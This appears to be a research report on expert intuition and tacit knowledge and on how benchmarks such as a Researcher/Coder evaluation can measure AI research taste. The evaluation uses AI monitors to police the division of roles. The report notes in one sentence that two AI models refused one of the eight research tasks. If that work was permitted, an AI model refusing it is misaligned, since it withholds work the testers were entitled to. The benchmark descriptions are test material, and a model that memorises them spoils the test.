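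Feedback can also teach people the wrong thing. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments in which this tends to happen "wicked". His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

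Less dramatic versions are common. Managers see how well the people they hired perform, but not how well the rejected candidates would have done. Larrick and Feiler point out that this makes it hard for managers to learn whether the qualities they look for matter. Similarly, a researcher doesn't see how the experiments she decided not to run would have turned out. She may also resemble the physician. A respected professor who believes in a line of work may give it her best students and most of the laboratory's computing time. These resources make it more likely to succeed than her other projects, and its success then seems to confirm her judgement.

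*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* defines a learning environment as kind if the setting in which people learn closely matches the setting in which they use what they have learned, and wicked if it does not. On this definition, even fast and accurate feedback can mislead a person who later applies the lesson in a different setting.

### Experts with and without expertise

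In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that psychologists disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds. Researchers on decision making had looked mainly at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had looked at fields such as physics, where the material stays the same. Drawing on earlier studies, he listed professions in which experienced people perform well and others in which they perform badly.

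| Good performance | Poor performance | On both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

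The lists fit the two conditions fairly well. A grain inspector looks at the same kinds of grain every day, while an admissions officer predicts the behaviour of young people and never sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists because they are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they think it is the norm. Auditors, for instance, may judge hard figures such as unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud much less well. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. Experts often cannot tell where their skill ends, and neither can the people who rely on them.

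Tasks that look almost identical can differ in this way. Larrick and Feiler note that a financial analyst can learn to judge what a company's stock is worth, but not whether its price will go up, because the price already reflects what other analysts know. Similarly, any professional American football team's scouts would choose college players much better than novices would, but no team reliably chooses better than the others, because all of them are good at it.

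So the presence of physicists and mathematicians on the first list is only weak evidence that expert intuition can be trusted in research. A physicist may recognise at once which principle solves a textbook problem and still be poor at guessing which open problem five years of work will solve. Choosing problems may even resemble the football draft. If a problem is obviously important and obviously solvable, somebody has probably solved it already. Researchers have to choose among the rest, where the cues they share no longer help much.

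### Clinicians and models of themselves

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) measured how much clinical psychologists' intuition added to a formula. Meehl had collected personality questionnaires from 861 patients at seven American hospitals and clinics. Every patient had been clearly diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic, and each questionnaire gave 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used these scores to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic. Clinicians at the time believed that this required judging the whole pattern of scores, so simply adding them up would work badly.

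For each clinician, Goldberg then calculated the 11 weights that best reproduced that clinician's own ratings. The resulting model reflected how much each score mattered to the clinician and contained no information about the true diagnoses. Yet 25 of the 29 models predicted the diagnoses better than the clinicians they imitated. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the others, they were still more accurate than the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons.

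| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the true diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | .28 |
| Typical model of a clinician | .31 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | .35 |
| Most accurate clinician | .39 |
| Simple formula (three scores added, two subtracted) | .44 |
| Best possible weighting of the 11 scores | .46 |

An equation that Goldberg took from earlier work on judgement explains how an imitation can beat the original:

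accuracy of the clinician = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is how well the best weighting predicts the diagnosis (.46), and Rₛ is how well the model predicts the clinician's own ratings (.77 on average). G is how closely the clinician's weighting agrees with the best one (.68). The second half of the equation covers anything useful the clinician sees in the pattern that no weighting can express. C measures this, and it averaged only .08.

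The model's accuracy is G × Rₑ, or .31. The clinician applies his own weighting inconsistently because he gets tired, bored or distracted, and multiplying by Rₛ lowers the figure to .24. His ability to recognise patterns then adds about .05, which gives .29, close to the .28 that Goldberg observed. In this task, then, the part of clinical judgement that a formula could not copy improved accuracy slightly, but the clinicians lost more through inconsistency. The average rating of all 29 clinicians was slightly more accurate than a model of that average, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

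Goldberg studied a single task, and the typical model's advantage was only .03. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 review by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covers 136 studies that compared professionals with formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas did better in 63 studies, professionals did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Kahneman and Klein do not take this as proof that the professionals were incompetent, because most of the tasks had weak cues and the formulas were often wrong too. People usually find strong cues if they get enough rapid feedback, but formulas are better at detecting weak cues and use them consistently.

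These studies provide little evidence about where the cues come from. The clinicians received 11 scores that someone else had devised. Klein's school points out that a formula needs an adequate list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and fairly stable conditions. Open-ended search often lacks all of these. Goldberg himself thought people should discover new cues when outcomes are known, and he called this the role of a scientist. A formula might rate proposed experiments more accurately than experts do without being any good at proposing them.

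### Do researchers get valid cues and clear feedback?

Designing an experiment includes deciding how large it should be. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), Tversky and Kahneman asked researchers to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had confirmed their theory with a statistically significant result (z = 2.23). The researchers then estimated the chance that 10 further subjects, analysed separately, would also give a significant result on a one-tailed test. The median answer was about 85%.

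If the true effect is as large as the first experiment suggested, z should come out at about 1.58 with half as many subjects (2.23 divided by the square root of two). Significance requires 1.645, so the right answer is a little under 50%, and lower still if the first result was partly luck. The participants were sophisticated methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, but they did not apply the rules they knew. Tversky and Kahneman advised researchers to calculate sample sizes instead of trusting their intuition.

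Years of running experiments had evidently not corrected the error, perhaps because the feedback was ambiguous. When a small experiment finds nothing, the sample, the procedure or the theory could be at fault, and the researcher can't tell which from the result alone. A researcher choosing training text could make a similar mistake by abandoning a good filter after one disappointing run.

Other research judgements may offer better cues or clearer feedback. The ratings below are inferences from Kahneman and Klein's theory, not measurements, because Kahneman and Klein did not rate AI researchers' tasks. The career totals are rough estimates for someone who works for 30 years, starts two training runs every working day, designs two new experiments a week, begins one or two projects a year and switches problems every two or three years.

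| Judgement | Stability of cues | Delay and clarity of feedback | Trials in a career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a training run | Fairly high: error curves behave alike in many runs, though good settings can change with the size of the model | Minutes to days; a number, with some noise | About 15,000 |
| Choosing the next experiment | Medium: some kinds of result recur, but each project has its own surprises | Hours to weeks; clear for the experiment chosen, absent for the ones passed over | About 3,000 |
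| Choosing a method for a project | Medium to low: tools and data change within a few years | Months; hard to separate from how well the team carried out the work | 30 to 60 |
| Choosing a problem | Probably low: success depends on unknown facts and on what other people discover | Years, sometimes never; mixed with luck, funding and fashion | 10 to 15 |

If the ratings are roughly right, experienced researchers should have good intuitions about training runs, but their hunches about which problems to work on should be much less reliable. A tester could check this by asking experts and able beginners to predict the outcomes of many choices of each type before the results are known. If the experts did no better than the beginners on training runs, or much better than them on which problems to work on, the ratings or the theory would need revising. The second row is the hardest to guess because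 it depends on how predictable experiments are, which researchers have begun to measure.

Researchers can also learn from other people's trials. Medical students begin with what earlier doctors learned from thousands of patients, and Larrick and Feiler regard such collective learning as a vital addition to personal experience. Similarly, a young scientist hears from her supervisor about earlier problems that proved unproductive. This could make her a better judge of problems than her own 10 or 15 trials would suggest. But she learns about those problems through other people's explanations of why they failed, and these may be wrong, just as doctors wrongly taught their students for centuries that bloodletting worked.

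Kahneman and Klein differ about cases near the bottom of the table. McKinsey Quarterly asked them whether major strategic decisions, including investments in research and development, take place in high-validity environments. Klein said they do not, but thought there was "enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions". Kahneman was warier, especially about nearly unique problems. He added that some leaders owe their reputation to risks that happened to pay off. The same may be true of scientists with one famous success, and a tester who recruits experts by reputation could not tell.

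### Beating a weak standard

In a low-validity environment, an AI system can outperform experts and still predict poorly. Goldberg's five-term formula beat all 29 clinicians without any understanding of psychosis, and its correlation of .44 means that it accounted for about 19% of the variation in the diagnoses (.44 squared). If a language model predicted the success of research projects somewhat better than a panel of professors, it might likewise have learned a few weak cues and applied them consistently. Its predictions could be very useful to a funding agency, but they would be weak evidence of research taste.

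A tester can guard against this by adding other standards. A simple formula shows how much of the score requires no judgement. The averaged answer of several experts is harder to beat than a typical individual's, as it was in Goldberg's study. The tester can also estimate how predictable the outcomes are, because a score of .44 is close to the limit if the best possible score is .46, but far from it if the best possible score is .90. If the experts do no better than able beginners at the judgement in the test, the comparison with people is nearly meaningless, and the tester has to rely on the outcomes alone.

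### Practice that no person could get

An AI system can also meet the second condition by getting far more practice than a person can. If a system practised on hour-long training runs, with one run on each of a thousand processors, it could see the results of 24,000 runs in a day, more than the researcher in the table sees in her career. It could also repeat a decision with only one thing changed, and learn about options that a person with 40 hours would have to pass over. If such tasks contain cues, a system that learns from its results should have a good chance of finding them, including weak ones that people miss.

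Extra processors help much less with learning to choose problems. If it takes five years to find out whether a problem was worth choosing, the system has to wait five years too. The company could train it on the history of science instead, but that history contains few results for the problems that nobody chose. If the outcome is unpredictable, practice won't help.

An AI system's strengths may therefore follow a different pattern from a person's. Someone who has chosen problems successfully for 20 years has usually also designed hundreds of experiments, so skill at one is some evidence of skill at the other. That evidence is imperfect even in people, because their expertise is fractionated. An AI system could be far better than any human at tuning training runs but no better than a student at choosing problems.

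The system's practice may also be wicked in the sense that it differs from the work the system is later used for. Tasks that a computer can score within an hour are convenient for training, and a system that has practised on thousands of them may have learned that trying something quickly is nearly always better than thinking about it for longer. That lesson would be wrong on projects with slow experiments. A tester could check for this by giving the same system and experts choices whose results take an hour, a week and six months to arrive, and seeing whether the system's advantage over the experts shrinks as the delay grows.

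## Can a written test capture knowledge that experts cannot put into words?

Most tests of AI systems are written by an expert in the field, who writes the questions and often a list of what a good answer should contain. If experts cannot put part of their skill into words, the test may miss it, however hard the questions are. How much it misses depends on whether experts cannot state what they know or have simply never been asked in the right way.

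### What interviews recover

The interviews that drew the early signs of infection out of the neonatal nurses used cognitive task analysis, a family of methods that start from particular incidents. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) describes its purpose as drawing out, recording and passing on tacit knowledge about how experts decide. Kahneman and Klein explain that researchers cannot expect people to give accurate reasons for their decisions, so the interviewer collects what they noticed and infers the reasons from that. The nurses had not been able to explain the cues themselves, but a second team confirmed them with nurses at another hospital and used them to build a training programme that spread widely.

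*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) gives an example of such an interview. Nineteen nurses from three hospitals talked about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of very small infants that killed 20 to 40% of those who developed it. Each nurse first recalled an infant they had rightly suspected of having the disease, and the interviewer went through the case with them along a timeline, as in the interviews with fire officers. The interviewer then made two harder requests, for a case where the nurse's hunch had been wrong and for one where the nurse had missed the early signs.

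Nursing textbooks often listed the signs of the disease without separating early ones from late ones, but the nurses responded to the two quite differently. An early digestive sign, such as a slightly larger belly, turns up in most infants on the ward and usually means little. A nurse who saw one or two of these would check the chart for an innocent explanation and start watching for signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity. If digestive signs and signs of infection appeared together, the nurse would usually alert a doctor or the nurse in charge. If a late sign appeared, such as a hard abdomen, the nurse would call the doctor at once.

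These rules fit on a page, and a tester could easily turn them into exam questions. But Militello was surprised to find few differences between the 14 experienced nurses, who averaged ten years in intensive care, and the five who had worked there for one to three years. She suggests that two years may be enough to learn the strategies. The experienced nurses may also have been better in ways that the interviews missed. Nobody measured how early or how accurately each nurse detected the disease, so the study cannot show which explanation is right. In either case, an exam based on these rules might give both groups the same mark.

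### What experts leave out

Experts who describe their work without such an interviewer leave out a lot. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation that opens a patient's airway. They compared the lessons with a full list of steps compiled with three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. In interviews afterwards, the teachers described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting.

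*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* similarly reports that trauma surgeons who described an emergency procedure from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps.

A test of research judgement is about decisions. A benchmark designer who asks a leading researcher to write down what makes an experiment worth running may get a list that omits most of the important choices, without either of them noticing.

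Both studies are small. The full list of steps for the airway operation also came from surgeons, so it contains only what at least one of them put into words. In Collins's terms, most of what interviews recover is probably relational tacit knowledge, which people could have stated all along. Anything no surgeon could state is missing from both the lesson and the list, and this kind of study cannot measure how much is missing.

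### Predicting what people prefer

Spangher and colleagues took a different approach to the knowledge that experts cannot put into words. If people in a field share a preference they cannot fully describe, a model that learns from examples of their choices should predict those choices better than a model that has only their descriptions.

Spangher and colleagues collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements about them from seven fields: software, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements came from ordinary activity, such as a conference accepting a paper, a jury giving a story a prize, or readers voting for a joke. The researchers used this data to build 42 prediction tasks and gave each task to three predictors, each with more information than the one before.

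The most limited predictor uses only computer programs, which can check, for instance, whether a software change makes a failing test pass. The middle one adds criteria written in words, such as whether a proof skips a step, and a language model scores each text on every criterion. The full predictor is a language model that Spangher and colleagues trained on the texts, the criterion scores and the record of which texts people had preferred, so it can also pick up patterns that nobody has named.

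The criteria came from automated searches. In one method, a language model is given texts with their outcomes, proposes criteria that would predict those outcomes, and is then shown the texts it got wrong. The searches also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

Spangher and colleagues in effect score a predictor by how often it ranks a text that people preferred above one that they passed over. Guessing gets half of the pairs right. In an invented example, the task is to tell funded grant proposals from rejected ones. Out of 100 pairs, the programs get 58 right, the programs and written criteria together get 71, and the full model gets 80. The articulability gap is the difference between the last two, 9 points. The full model beats guessing by 30 points, and the programs and written criteria together account for 21 of those,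 or 70%. The gap is the other 30% of the preference that the full model could recover.

Creative writing and academic peer review had the largest gaps, at 34 to 39% of recoverable preference. In academia, written criteria accounted for 64% of what the full model could predict about paper prizes, 61% for conference acceptance and 58% for citations. Software and mathematics, often treated as fields where a computer can check the answer, had gaps of up to 28% and 26%. Programs that checked whether mathematical answers were correct barely predicted which answer the asker had accepted.

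Unexpectedly, written criteria captured about 85% of the preference behind votes for jokes. One of the strongest criteria was "virality/shareability", which is easy to write down but useless to a reader who doesn't already know what makes a joke spread. A language model has read enough jokes to apply it. How much of a preference written criteria miss therefore depends on who reads them as well as on the field, and a plainly worded criterion can rely heavily on the grader's tacit knowledge.

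The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement (a correlation of .46 across 28 tasks), and crowd votes were harder to put into words than experts' deliberate picks. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. The pattern is suggestive, but a story site and a prize jury differ in many ways besides the number of judges.

When the full model and the criteria gave different predictions about which paper would be cited more, the full model was correct 4.4 times as often as the criteria. When their predictions about acceptance differed, it was correct 2.1 times as often.

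### How firm is the gap?

The searches may have missed some criteria. Spangher and colleagues estimated the value of those criteria with a method ecologists use to count unseen species. If most of the animals in the latest trap belong to known species, few species remain to be found. Likewise, if 46% of the latest proposed criteria are new, about 46% of the supply is probably still undiscovered. For citations, the discovered 54% had added 4.8 points, so the undiscovered 46% should add about 4.8 × 46/54, or 4 points.

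They also ran other published search methods on the same tasks and pooled the results. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each predictor ranked correctly in six of the tasks.

| Which texts did people prefer? | Full model | All written criteria found | With allowance for undiscovered criteria | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with more citations | 88.4 | 72.6 | 76.6 | 11.8 |
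| Stories with more votes | 79.2 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 8.0 |
| Accepted answers to mathematics questions | 64.4 | 57.5 | 57.6 | 6.8 |
| Papers picked for a spotlight or talk | 59.4 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 2.1 |
| Jokes with more votes | 74.7 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 1.3 |
| Most-read BBC articles | 82.2 | 76.3 | 82.7 | −0.5 |

Across the 13 tasks with such an estimate, the gap averaged 38% of recoverable preference with Spangher and colleagues' own criteria, and 21% with everyone's criteria and the allowance. So nearly half of the original gap came from things that could be written down but that the first search had not found. The percentages for whole fields are also rough. The row for accepted mathematics answers implies a gap of nearly half, well above the 26% that the main text gives as the maximum for mathematics.

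The allowance is less reliable than it appears. Spangher and colleagues tested it by cutting their searches short at 30 points and checking whether the later rounds gained more than predicted. According to a footnote in the paper, the allowance was large enough every time, but the appendix, which goes through the 30 points one by one, lists 18 successes, two borderline cases and ten failures. Five of the failures came at points where the search had gained nothing so far, which made the allowance zero.

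It also assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first. For tacit knowledge, this assumption is the most worrying one, because a cue that experts struggle to state will probably come up late or never. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for this study, and nobody interviewed experts as Militello interviewed the nurses. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that an expert's rubric might contain criteria that theirs lacked.

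The gap could also be too large because the full model had learned something irrelevant, such as the time of day when people posted their stories. Spangher and colleagues searched for such patterns and removed them. This lowered the full model's score on the story task by about five points, a substantial drop given that the gap was eight. Other explanations had less effect. Better wording of the criteria added at most five points, and a better judge to apply them added about three. Two people also read 50 high-gap texts per task and described what they had in common, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but they often could not define these qualities further. No attempt to name what was missing closed more than 2.5 points of the gap.

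Such criteria therefore probably miss something real in some fields, including peer review, but less than the headline figures suggest. Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge as a person holds it. The full model may predict a reviewer's choice from patterns that the reviewer never used. Citation counts also measure attention, which depends only partly on quality. Every judgement in the collection concerns a finished text, but a researcher choosing her next experiment has no such text to react to, so the peer review figures are at best an indirect guide to that kind of judgement.

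### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

Biologists have traditionally learned much of their laboratory skill by working beside someone who already had it, so biology is a useful field for comparing a written test with practice.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and diagnosing what went wrong in an experiment, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, and 172 of them include images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For each question, the person or model taking the test must pick every correct statement from a list. With five statements, random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

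Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, note that the leading AI model in the original study outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities. They then gave the test to novices, who scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% when they could also use AI models. Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, scored 22.2%. Only ten novices took the written tests in the study, switching between the two conditions, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. On most of the study's tests, the best model alone did better than the novices who used models.

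On written tests, then, a novice with an AI model looked like an expert. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same kind of help made a difference in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

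Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

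The trial had only nine successes in total, so its main comparison could have missed a considerable benefit. Its planners had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates that occurred, a trial of this size had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result therefore provides evidence against a very large effect of the 2025 models on novices, but little evidence for or against a moderate one.

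Tacit knowledge that the written test missed may not explain the whole difference between the two studies, because several other things changed too. The 94% figure describes a model answering questions by itself, after an expert had already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and decided what to ask. In the laboratory, a novice had to do all of that, judge whether the answer made sense and then carry it out by hand. Hong and colleagues point out that a beginner may fail to recognise a wrong answer or not know what to ask next. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching somebody do the work taught them things that text did not.

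Tasks that seemed to rely more on tacit knowledge were not consistently harder, either. Growing cells requires clean technique and the ability to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy, skills people usually learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues had therefore expected it to be hard, but more than half of the novices without AI managed it.

The trial measured novices with assistance, so its low completion rates do not measure the models' ability on its own. The results are consistent with two explanations. A model may have excellent judgement about an experiment but be of little use to somebody who cannot describe what is in the dish, or it may have learned to recognise correct statements in a list without being able to direct an experiment from beginning to end. A researcher who trains language models needs far less manual skill than a biologist, but noticing the right thing and asking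 about it remain just as important.

The form of the written test matters as well. For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI removed the answer choices from 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols, so that models had to explain the fix in their own words. Every model tested scored below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates. On a separate set of virology questions in the same model card, all the models scored above the human average. The two sets differ in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, and the results date from August 2025. Still, answer choices narrow the search for the test-taker in a way that open-ended problems do not.

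### Grading research by rubric

A tester who removes the multiple-choice options still needs a way to grade the answers. Testers often use a rubric, a set of written criteria that a person or a language model applies to each answer, such as a research plan or a follow-up paper written by an agent.

For the nine-language task, a rubric might give marks for starting with a simple baseline, changing one thing at a time and repeating a run when the difference is small. A careful student could follow this sound advice. But two plans could both earn full marks even if one tested how often to repeat the scarce Zulu text and the other used its twenty experiments on a setting that hardly matters. An experienced researcher might see at once which plan was better. Adding "tests something important" to the rubric wouldn't solve this, because the grader would still have to judge what is important.

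Selecting answers by rubric may also favour stated criteria at the expense of unstated preferences. Spangher and colleagues had language models write 18 candidate answers to each prompt, then ranked the answers both by the written criteria and by the full model. On average, the full model's top-ranked answer fell at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top-ranked answer reached only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. Choosing by the criteria therefore lost more of the unstated preference than choosing by the full model lost of the stated one. The difference is modest, and no human judged these answers. But a developer who trains a system against a rubric makes this kind of choice many thousands of times, so the loss could build up. Spangher and colleagues left experiments on such training for later work.

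A tester can measure how much expert judgment a rubric misses before relying on it. Several experts rank a sample of plans without seeing the rubric, and someone else scores the same plans with it. Suppose two experts typically agree on which plan is better in 80 of 100 pairs, and the rubric agrees with an expert in 65. Chance would give 50, so the experts beat chance by 30 pairs and the rubric by 15, which means the rubric captures about half of what the experts share. That may be enough to tell a competent plan from a hopeless one, but it is a poor basis for ranking two strong systems whose plans are close in quality.

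Better criteria would help, and the example of the nurses suggests how to get them. An interviewer could ask a researcher about an experiment she rightly expected to fail, one she wrongly expected to fail, and one whose promise she missed, rather than asking her what makes a good experiment. Her answers might provide rubric items that close some of the gap. Those items would need to be checked against results, since experts can agree with one another and be wrong. In the nine-language task, the prediction error provides that check once somebody has carried out the plan competently.

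## Can a test separate choosing experiments from carrying them out?

A researcher with a good idea for the nine-language task still needs working code to test it. If her program reads the wrong files, she scores lower, just as she would with a bad idea. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", and for a test of judgement that means keeping programming skill out of the score.

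The best-known tests of 2024 measured choosing experiments and carrying them out together. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gave AI agents 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, and up to 24 hours for each. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. Agents often failed to hand in a valid entry, and some ran commands that overloaded the machine and ended the attempt. The software steering the model also affected results. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with one program and 0.8% with another. RE-Bench, from the same year, compared agents with human experts on AI research tasks. According to *K-Bench* (2026), the agents scored higher than the experts when both had two hours and lower when both had eight. *PaperBench* (2025) reports a similar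 pattern in attempts to replicate published papers, where the model o1 led at first and people overtook it after 24 hours. A final score cannot show whether the people did better over longer periods because they chose better next steps or because they were better at repairing broken code.

One way to separate the two skills is to sort the errors in failed attempts. *EXP-Bench* (2025) did this and found that 39.7% of attempts lacked an essential part of the implementation, while 16.1% had incomplete or wrongly classified variables in the design. But if an agent's code never runs, this method can't show what the agent would have done with the result. A model can also be much better at one skill than the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that on optimisation problems, recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours, but the models solved few complex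 debugging problems.

### The Researcher and the Coder

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal (October 2026) divides the work between two roles. The Researcher, the person or model under test, decides which experiments to run and interprets the results but never writes experiment code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the numbers. Nobody tells the Coder whether the Researcher is a person or a model.

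The equal-share run in the nine-language task shows how much the Researcher has to specify. She sets the shares and tells the Coder to take whole documents in the order they come, shuffle them across languages, and leave the training settings at their defaults. She also asks for the error in each language, the number of repeats and the training curve. The Coder then assembles the text and starts the run, which she can watch.

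At the end, she receives nine errors and their average, measured on a validation set of the same kind of text as the final test. She does not see the test scores.

Two more AI models enforce the division. One reads each proposal before the Coder does and rejects it if it contains code, specifies where files should go, would reveal test data, or leaves research decisions to the Coder. "Remove the junk", for instance, would presumably fail, because the Coder would have to decide what counts as junk. In a trial, this monitor's decisions matched Jaffe and Sherburn's labels on all 30 proposals. The other monitor checks the Coder's reports for test scores and for advice. If the Coder remarked that a filter looked promising, the Researcher would be relying on the Coder's taste.

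People had more trouble with this format than the leading models did. In the best human attempts, the monitor rejected an average of 5.6 proposals, compared with fewer than one per run for Opus 5.5, Anthropic's highest-scoring model on the test. Three quarters of the rejected human proposals left out too much. The rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing time and the last ten, so the experts were partly learning how to write for the Coder. Rejections used no computing time, and Jaffe and Sherburn do not regard them as clear evidence that the format held people back.

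The format requires an expert to spell out details that she might normally leave unsaid or settle while typing. She can still propose an experiment on a hunch, without giving reasons, as long as she describes it completely.

### Eight tasks and 24 experts

The eight tasks, some of which use images, include choosing training text, training and fine-tuning language models, predicting human preferences, and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks and keep them secret so that no model can learn the solutions in training. (The nine-language task is a sample they did not use.) They also chose tasks where the best possible score is far above what an expert can reach, to leave room for stronger models.

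Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. Computing time counts only while the H100 graphics processor is busy, so thinking uses none of it. The Researcher can run only one experiment at a time.

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and had research experience related to their tasks. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Each of the 20 models generally made six attempts per task.

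### Two ways to keep score

Suppose the best expert finishes the nine-language task with an average error of 4.10 after 40 hours. A model reaches 4.10 after 20 hours and finishes at 4.00. (These errors are invented.) Because the two attempts end at different scores, Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker one, 4.10:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach 4.10 ÷ model's hours to reach 4.10 = 40 ÷ 20 = 2

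If the model had finished at only 4.30, and the expert had passed that level after 10 hours, the multiplier would be 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A model's overall figure is a geometric mean, taken first over its attempts at each task and then over the tasks, so being four times as efficient on one task and a quarter as efficient on another averages to 1.

The calculation ignores how far a model surpasses the expert's best score. It counts only the time the model took to reach that score, so the model above would get a 2 whether it finished at 4.09 or at 3.50. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with the best runs of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result into expert units. If a model is twice as efficient as those runs, and those runs are 1.5 times as efficient as the expert, the model gets a 3. The conversion rate varies up to ninefold between tasks, so they estimate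 it separately for each task.

The performance multiplier measures how good the final result is, regardless of how long it took. A deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's final solution scores 1. If the weak solution has an error of 5.00, then the expert reduced the error by 0.90 and the model reduced it by 1.00, so the model's performance multiplier is 1.00 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.11.

The table gives results for some of the models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Fable 5.1 is another Anthropic model, and GPT-6 Astra is from OpenAI.

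| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
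| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table that clearly beat the expert baseline. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight tasks, but Opus 5.5's compute multiplier is still 2.25 when every model and the experts are compared on the other seven.

### Fast and slow progress in the same runs

According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 (8.4 to 29.8), with no significant acceleration.

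Both figures can be right because progress on a task slows over time. For example, if an expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, each doubling of time adds 0.1. A model that is twice as efficient would reach 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. A model that is four times as efficient would reach 1.0 after 10 hours and 1.2 after 40. Doubling the compute multiplier from 2 to 4 therefore raises the performance multiplier only from 1.1 to 1.2.

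The real results are similar. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold and the performance multiplier rose from 1.01 to 1.14, or about 0.09 for each doubling of the compute multiplier. The newer model would help a laboratory a lot if it wants the expert's result sooner, but much less if it wants the best result it can get from 40 hours. Whether experimental taste has accelerated therefore depends on which gain one means.

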